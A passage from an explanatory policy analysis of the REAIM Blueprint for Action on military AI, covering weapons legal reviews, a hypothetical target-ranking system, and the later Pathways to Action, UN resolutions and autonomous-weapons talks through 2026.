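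The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol, but both conduct reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. The ICRC argues that a duty to review also follows from the Geneva Conventions, which require states to "ensure respect" for humanitarian law. Buchan accepts a narrower version of this argument, under which a state must review a weapon before fielding it, but only for compliance with humanitarian law.

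AI is hard to fit into this system, especially when the software is not itself a weapon. Lawyers commonly define a "means of warfare" as equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability. Buchan concludes that, under this definition, three systems Israel used in Gaza require review. Lavender marks suspected militants as possible targets, Gospel identifies buildings, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. They count as means of warfare because they help choose targets, even though humans make the final decisions. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not count. The United States, however, reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it could reach a different conclusion about the same software.

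Even after lawyers settle the definition, it is unclear which of an AI system's frequent updates require a new review. Buchan would require one only after a material change, such as turning defensive cyber software into a tool for attacks, while Australia plans reviews throughout the life of an autonomous weapon. Contracts can also prevent companies from sharing the performance data that reviewers need. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), recommend that states spend less effort on whether a system is a "weapon" or "new" and instead ask whether the law regulates any of its functions, then check that the system can comply. This approach suits decision-support software better, because advice about whom to attack has legal consequences whether or not the software counts as a weapon.

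Paragraph 11 is weaker than what the treaty already requires of parties to the protocol, because it encourages procedures while the treaty requires reviews. The 2026 text is stronger than the Blueprint in inviting states to "conduct legal reviews", but it limits these to "weapons, means, and methods of warfare". The Blueprint's phrase has no such limit and could cover any military software. A government that does not consider targeting software a weapon, means or method of warfare could therefore follow the 2026 text without reviewing that software.

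Legal review could also contribute to the confidence-building and exchange of good practices that paragraph 11 encourages, because a government can explain its review method without revealing the result for a secret weapon. France has recommended such exchanges, Australia has published a guide to its reviews, and the 2026 text lists sharing review methods among its voluntary measures.

### Innovation and the timing of adoption

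In paragraph 12, endorsers stress that work on responsible AI can proceed alongside research, development, experimentation and innovation and does "not hamper" them. This assurance probably made the Blueprint easier to endorse for governments that fear falling behind. It cannot always be true, because testing takes time and money, and the legal review that Article 36 requires from the study stage ought to end a project if it finds the weapon unlawful.

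The Call addressed this tension more openly, warning about adopting AI both too late and too early. The Blueprint contains neither warning, so its endorsers did not have to say what they would do when a commander wants a system before testing is finished. However, paragraph 12 does not list deployment among the activities to protect, and a government could reasonably cite that omission to justify delaying a system's deployment.

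### An invented example: software that ranks targets

Suppose an army buys software that uses drone video, phone signals and reports of earlier fighting to rank the buildings in a town by how likely each is to contain an enemy command post. The top building scores 91 out of 100, but the software doesn't show why. A commander with three minutes to decide approves a strike on the building, which turns out to be a clinic.

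| Paragraph | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The software belongs to a class that deserves "particular policy attention" | What that attention should involve |
| 9(c) | The army cannot pass responsibility to the software | Whether the commander, the analysts, the buyers or the developers must answer for the strike |
| 9(e) | People must have an appropriate part in the process | Whether three minutes and an approval button are enough |
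| 9(f) | The commander should be able to understand and explain the score | How much understanding is adequate, and whether the army may use scores that nobody can explain |
| 10 | Testing, training and monitoring are subjects for further discussion | Whether the army had to test the software with commanders under time pressure |
| 11 | States should develop effective legal review procedures | Whether this software needed a review, and whether an update would require another |

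Existing law gives the commander more guidance than these six provisions do. According to the ICRC, a human must determine whether the building is a lawful target and must consider all the information reasonably available, including the software's output. A commander who relied on the score alone would be a "human rubber stamp". The ICRC also considers a legal review compulsory if the software is part of how the army expects to use a weapon, and wants that review to take automation bias into account.

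The software's ranking influences the commander's decision before the commander considers any building. A building ranked fortieth may get no attention, while the one ranked first already looks like a target. Even careful approval by the commander would not reveal whether the software had left out a better target or missed signs that the first building was a clinic. Someone would have to examine the data and the ranking method to find that out, and paragraph 9(f) encourages such an examination but does not require it.

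## What does it say about future governance, and what followed?

Paragraphs 13 to 20 leave the unsettled questions about military AI to future talks and describe how governments should conduct those talks. They propose no treaty and create no body, deadline, reporting duty or budget. The Blueprint comes closest to new rules in paragraph 10, which lists "international normative frameworks" as a subject for further discussion.

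### Talks among unequal states

In paragraph 13, endorsers recognize that the talks should build a common understanding of what AI can and cannot do, and of how armed forces might use it. Governments cannot agree on a rule for decision-support systems if one delegation is thinking of a program that labels maps and another is thinking of one that ranks people for attack. The Call to Action had a similar aim in 2023 and mentioned "myth busting". The Pathways to Action still called for "shared understandings" in 2026.

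Under paragraph 14, the talks should be open and inclusive, because states are at different stages of adopting military AI and have different security concerns. This helps countries with little military AI to influence rules that may later apply to them. It also lets any government argue that a common standard does not suit its circumstances, much as Pakistan did when it abstained on the nuclear resolution in 2025.

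Paragraph 18 recommends a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" that can keep pace with the technology, but leaves open whether that means guidelines or a treaty. The word "flexible" favours guidelines, because governments can revise them more easily than a treaty. A supporter of a treaty could answer that a treaty with technical annexes, updated every few years, is flexible too.

In paragraph 20, endorsers commit to continuing global and regional dialogue, and call responsible military AI "a task of generations" that requires engagement with young people. The reference to youth probably reflects the interests of the host, South Korea. It also sponsors a UN resolution on youth and disarmament, according to Kayla Lee's *Two ROK-led resolutions simultaneously adopted at UNGA 1st committee*. A timescale of generations fits poorly with the rapid development mentioned in paragraph 18, and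 neither paragraph sets a deadline for the talks to produce results.

### Capacity-building without a budget

The Blueprint gives developing countries a larger role than the 2023 Call did. The Call mentioned them as states that should share in the benefits of military AI and get help with its risks. Paragraph 15 of the Blueprint adds the aim of their "full participation" in discussions on governance. A country whose defence ministry has no engineers or lawyers who understand AI can do little in a negotiation except react to other countries' drafts. Paragraph 16 commits endorsers to cooperate in closing the knowledge gap.

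The regional consultations before the Seoul summit help explain this change. Harjani wrote in his January 2025 commentary for RSIS that smaller and poorer countries used them to work out their own positions, and that the consultations stressed capacity-building and regional coordination. However, the Blueprint does not specify who should provide the training or pay for it.

Because of this gap, Harjani complained that the text lacked guidance and resources, and he proposed working groups led by the co-hosts. He also suggested making the regional consultations permanent. He argued that governments might be more willing to pay for regional work than for a global body because they would have more influence over it. He saw a difficulty in Southeast Asia, where the ASEAN states prefer not to interfere in each other's affairs and might resist joint work on something as sensitive as legal reviews.

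The Pathways adopts part of the regional idea. It recommends regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts, but provides no money for them and does not mention working groups.

### Data, companies and researchers

The Blueprint is weaker on data than the text it replaced. In 2023, endorsers affirmed that armed forces should collect, use, share and delete data for AI in ways consistent with international law. They added that mechanisms for data protection and data quality "should be established and ensured from the early design phase onwards", including for training data. Paragraph 17 of the Blueprint acknowledges only that states and others "need to engage in further discussions" on such mechanisms. It omits data quality and training data, although the Blueprint mentions biased data as a risk elsewhere.

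Harjani nonetheless counted data governance among the Blueprint's three most promising subjects. But he noted that military data is sensitive and that governments have no incentive to let outsiders examine it, which may explain the retreat. The Pathways returns to firmer language but concentrates on security. It recommends stronger measures against theft, poisoning and other manipulation of data, and leaves out the 2023 principle on lawful collection.

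The Call also addressed companies and researchers directly. It urged companies to promote responsible use and share good practices, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. It offered support for research, especially on how people and machines work together, and invited universities and think tanks to propose practical solutions. The Blueprint mostly lists these groups alongside states, although paragraph 11 invites them to join exchanges and circulate case studies.

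The difference matters because companies make many of the choices that later constrain a commander, such as which data a system uses and how it displays a recommendation. The Pathways has a separate section for industry, academia and civil society, with recommendations on interpretability research and user interface design.

UNIDIR has since begun work on voluntary guidelines for companies. Its director, Robin Geiss, announced consultations with defence firms, software developers and investors in October 2026, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

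### The forums in paragraph 19

Paragraph 19 lists the other places where governments were already discussing military AI.

| Forum or text | What it is | How it reaches a result |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM summits and regional events | Meetings of governments, companies, researchers and civil society | Each state decides whether to endorse |
| Global Commission | An expert body that the Dutch government set up after the 2023 summit | Experts write a report |
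| Political Declaration | A US-led, non-binding text of 2023 on military AI and autonomy | Each state decides whether to endorse |
| LAWS expert group | Talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties | Consensus |
| UN Disarmament Commission | A body of all UN members that makes recommendations | Consensus |
| Conference on Disarmament | A Geneva body of 65 states for negotiating disarmament treaties | Consensus |
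| General Assembly resolution 78/241 | Austria's 2023 resolution, which asked the UN Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons | Majority vote |

The Blueprint stresses that these efforts should be "synergistic and complementary", but it does not divide the work among them. Governments could discuss the same armed drone as an autonomous weapon in the expert group, as a high-impact application at a REAIM summit and as a threat to peace in the General Assembly. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* called the result fragmented and warned that even large states struggle to staff so many meetings. The overlap also helps governments shut out of one forum, because they can take part in another. Russia, for example, is not invited to REAIM but belongs to the expert group.

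### The Global Commission's report and the Pathways to Action

The Global Commission published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025, and a side event at the General Assembly presented it to diplomats the next month. Harjani and Liu compared the report's five core recommendations with the Pathways. The Pathways included the two on grounding military AI in law and ethics and on national policies that keep humans responsible. They left out the other three, which were a binding agreement on nuclear weapons, a permanent mechanism for dialogue, and a central network of experts to help with capacity-building.

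The last two omissions were a permanent mechanism, which would have hosted the dialogue promised in paragraph 20 of the Blueprint, and an expert network, which would have provided staff for the cooperation promised in paragraph 16. Harjani and Liu thought states avoided both because new multilateral bodies cost money to sustain.

The Pathways is more practical about what governments can do at home. Its endorsers were "convinced that the time has come to take steps towards operationalization" of the earlier principles, and nine of its 28 paragraphs concern national measures. They include:

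- audit trails and incident reports throughout a system's life;
- a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer;
- training and familiarisation before personnel use a system in operations;
- testing for defined uses, with testing requirements written into procurement.

In the hypothetical strike on a clinic, an audit trail could show investigators which data had produced the score of 91. The Blueprint says personnel should be able to trace an output, which would be hard without such a record.

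The Pathways also warns that AI may advance faster than the methods for checking it. It mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning AI that would match or exceed people across most tasks. Neither earlier REAIM text had raised that possibility.

But the 2026 document still only invites governments to act, and some of its wording is as weak as that of the 2024 Blueprint. It asks them only to "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" the appointment of a focal point. The main advance is in paragraphs such as the one on audit trails, where the verb is "maintain" and a reader can check whether a government has done it.

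### Why fewer states signed

Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the Pathways on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The total later rose to 45, still 16 fewer than the Blueprint had at the close of its summit. Brunei, which had endorsed the Blueprint, is not on the list kept by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and neither are the United States and China.

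Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR, who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates also said tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign any joint agreement. Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a prisoner's dilemma in which each government sees the case for restrictions but fears its adversaries will not accept them. Harjani and Liu added that the summit had been postponed from the second half of 2025 to February 2026 and had lost momentum.

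These explanations are hard to separate, because the text became more specific as relations worsened. Afina's explains why a government might endorse the Blueprint but refuse the Pathways even if its foreign policy had not changed. It explains the American refusal less well, since Washington had by then turned against most international work on the subject.

### The change in US policy

Under President Biden, the United States helped drive the first two REAIM summits and launched the Political Declaration, under which states held a plenary meeting and set up working groups. That process stopped after the change of administration in 2025. Just Security noted that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle. The strategy calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and limits military AI to "any lawful use".

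The United States also changed its position at the United Nations. It supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed its successor a year later, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation said the text risked "creating a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The resolution arranged only a three-day meeting and a written summary, so the objection was to where the talks might lead. In 2026 the United States also opposed putting emerging technologies on the agenda of the UN Disarmament Commission, which then met only informally.

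The US withdrawal is only partial. The United States has not rejected REAIM as firmly as it has rejected a UN role in governing AI. According to Geiss, it is one of five nuclear powers that fund the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which UNIDIR opened in June 2026. Rival powers may find a research centre easier to support because it cannot make binding rules.

### The UN process

Within weeks of the Seoul summit, REAIM hosts the Netherlands and South Korea proposed General Assembly Resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and civil society on military AI. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe the resulting 2025 report as the first by a Secretary-General on the subject. In the report, the Secretary-General recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" for military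 AI.

The two governments followed with resolution 80/58, which the Assembly adopted in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with China in favour. The Blueprint never had that much support, but the two totals are not directly comparable, because every UN member can vote in the Assembly, while REAIM depends on which states attend and are willing to join. Voting for a meeting also commits a government to less than endorsing principles for its own armed forces.

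The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that speakers discussed the Maven Smart System, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants did not agree on any of them, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures, but most participants thought further consultations would be useful.

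Most states also wanted a new UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. China supported the idea of a new process. Russia accepted the idea of talks if they worked by consensus and included all the big powers, and it proposed the Disarmament Commission as the venue. Russia also called REAIM "destructive" and described it as an attempt by a narrow group to impose ready-made solutions on others.

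Just Security suggested that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to take part, because each could block outcomes it disliked. That would make the forum more representative, but it would also let the governments most opposed to new rules veto them. The forum could adopt stronger recommendations by majority vote, though perhaps without the states that have the most advanced military AI.

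The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, meets in October, but in 2026 the conference that would decide the future of the autonomous weapons talks was not due until November. Sponsors of a military AI process therefore had to either start it without knowing whether those talks would continue, or wait and lose time. By the end of October, 163 states had backed a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. It is unclear whether the committee also acted that autumn on the proposed working group for military AI.

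### Autonomous weapons and the road to Nairobi

In early September, nearly 130 countries in the LAWS expert group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons systems, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the November conference launch negotiations on rules.

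They did not succeed. On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing states to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), Russia blocked formal negotiations, and activists also blamed the United States for weakening the language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might see it less positively. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

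The outcome also affects military AI beyond autonomous weapons. Just Security had predicted in February that pressure to seek a treaty on autonomous weapons through the General Assembly would grow if the conference did not agree to negotiate. States would then be unlikely to accept a second formal process on military AI, and would have to either merge the two subjects or postpone the broader one. Merging them would bring decision-support software into the treaty talks but give opponents more to object to.

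According to Just Security, Kenya used the June exchanges to announce the Nairobi summit, planned for April 2027. Only four of the 45 states that endorsed the Pathways are African: Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal. Just Security suggested that the organisers give countries of the global south better access to the companies that develop the technology. Harjani and Liu had already argued that any further summit should focus on implementing limits on military AI, since the series had produced three outcome documents and did not need a fourth.
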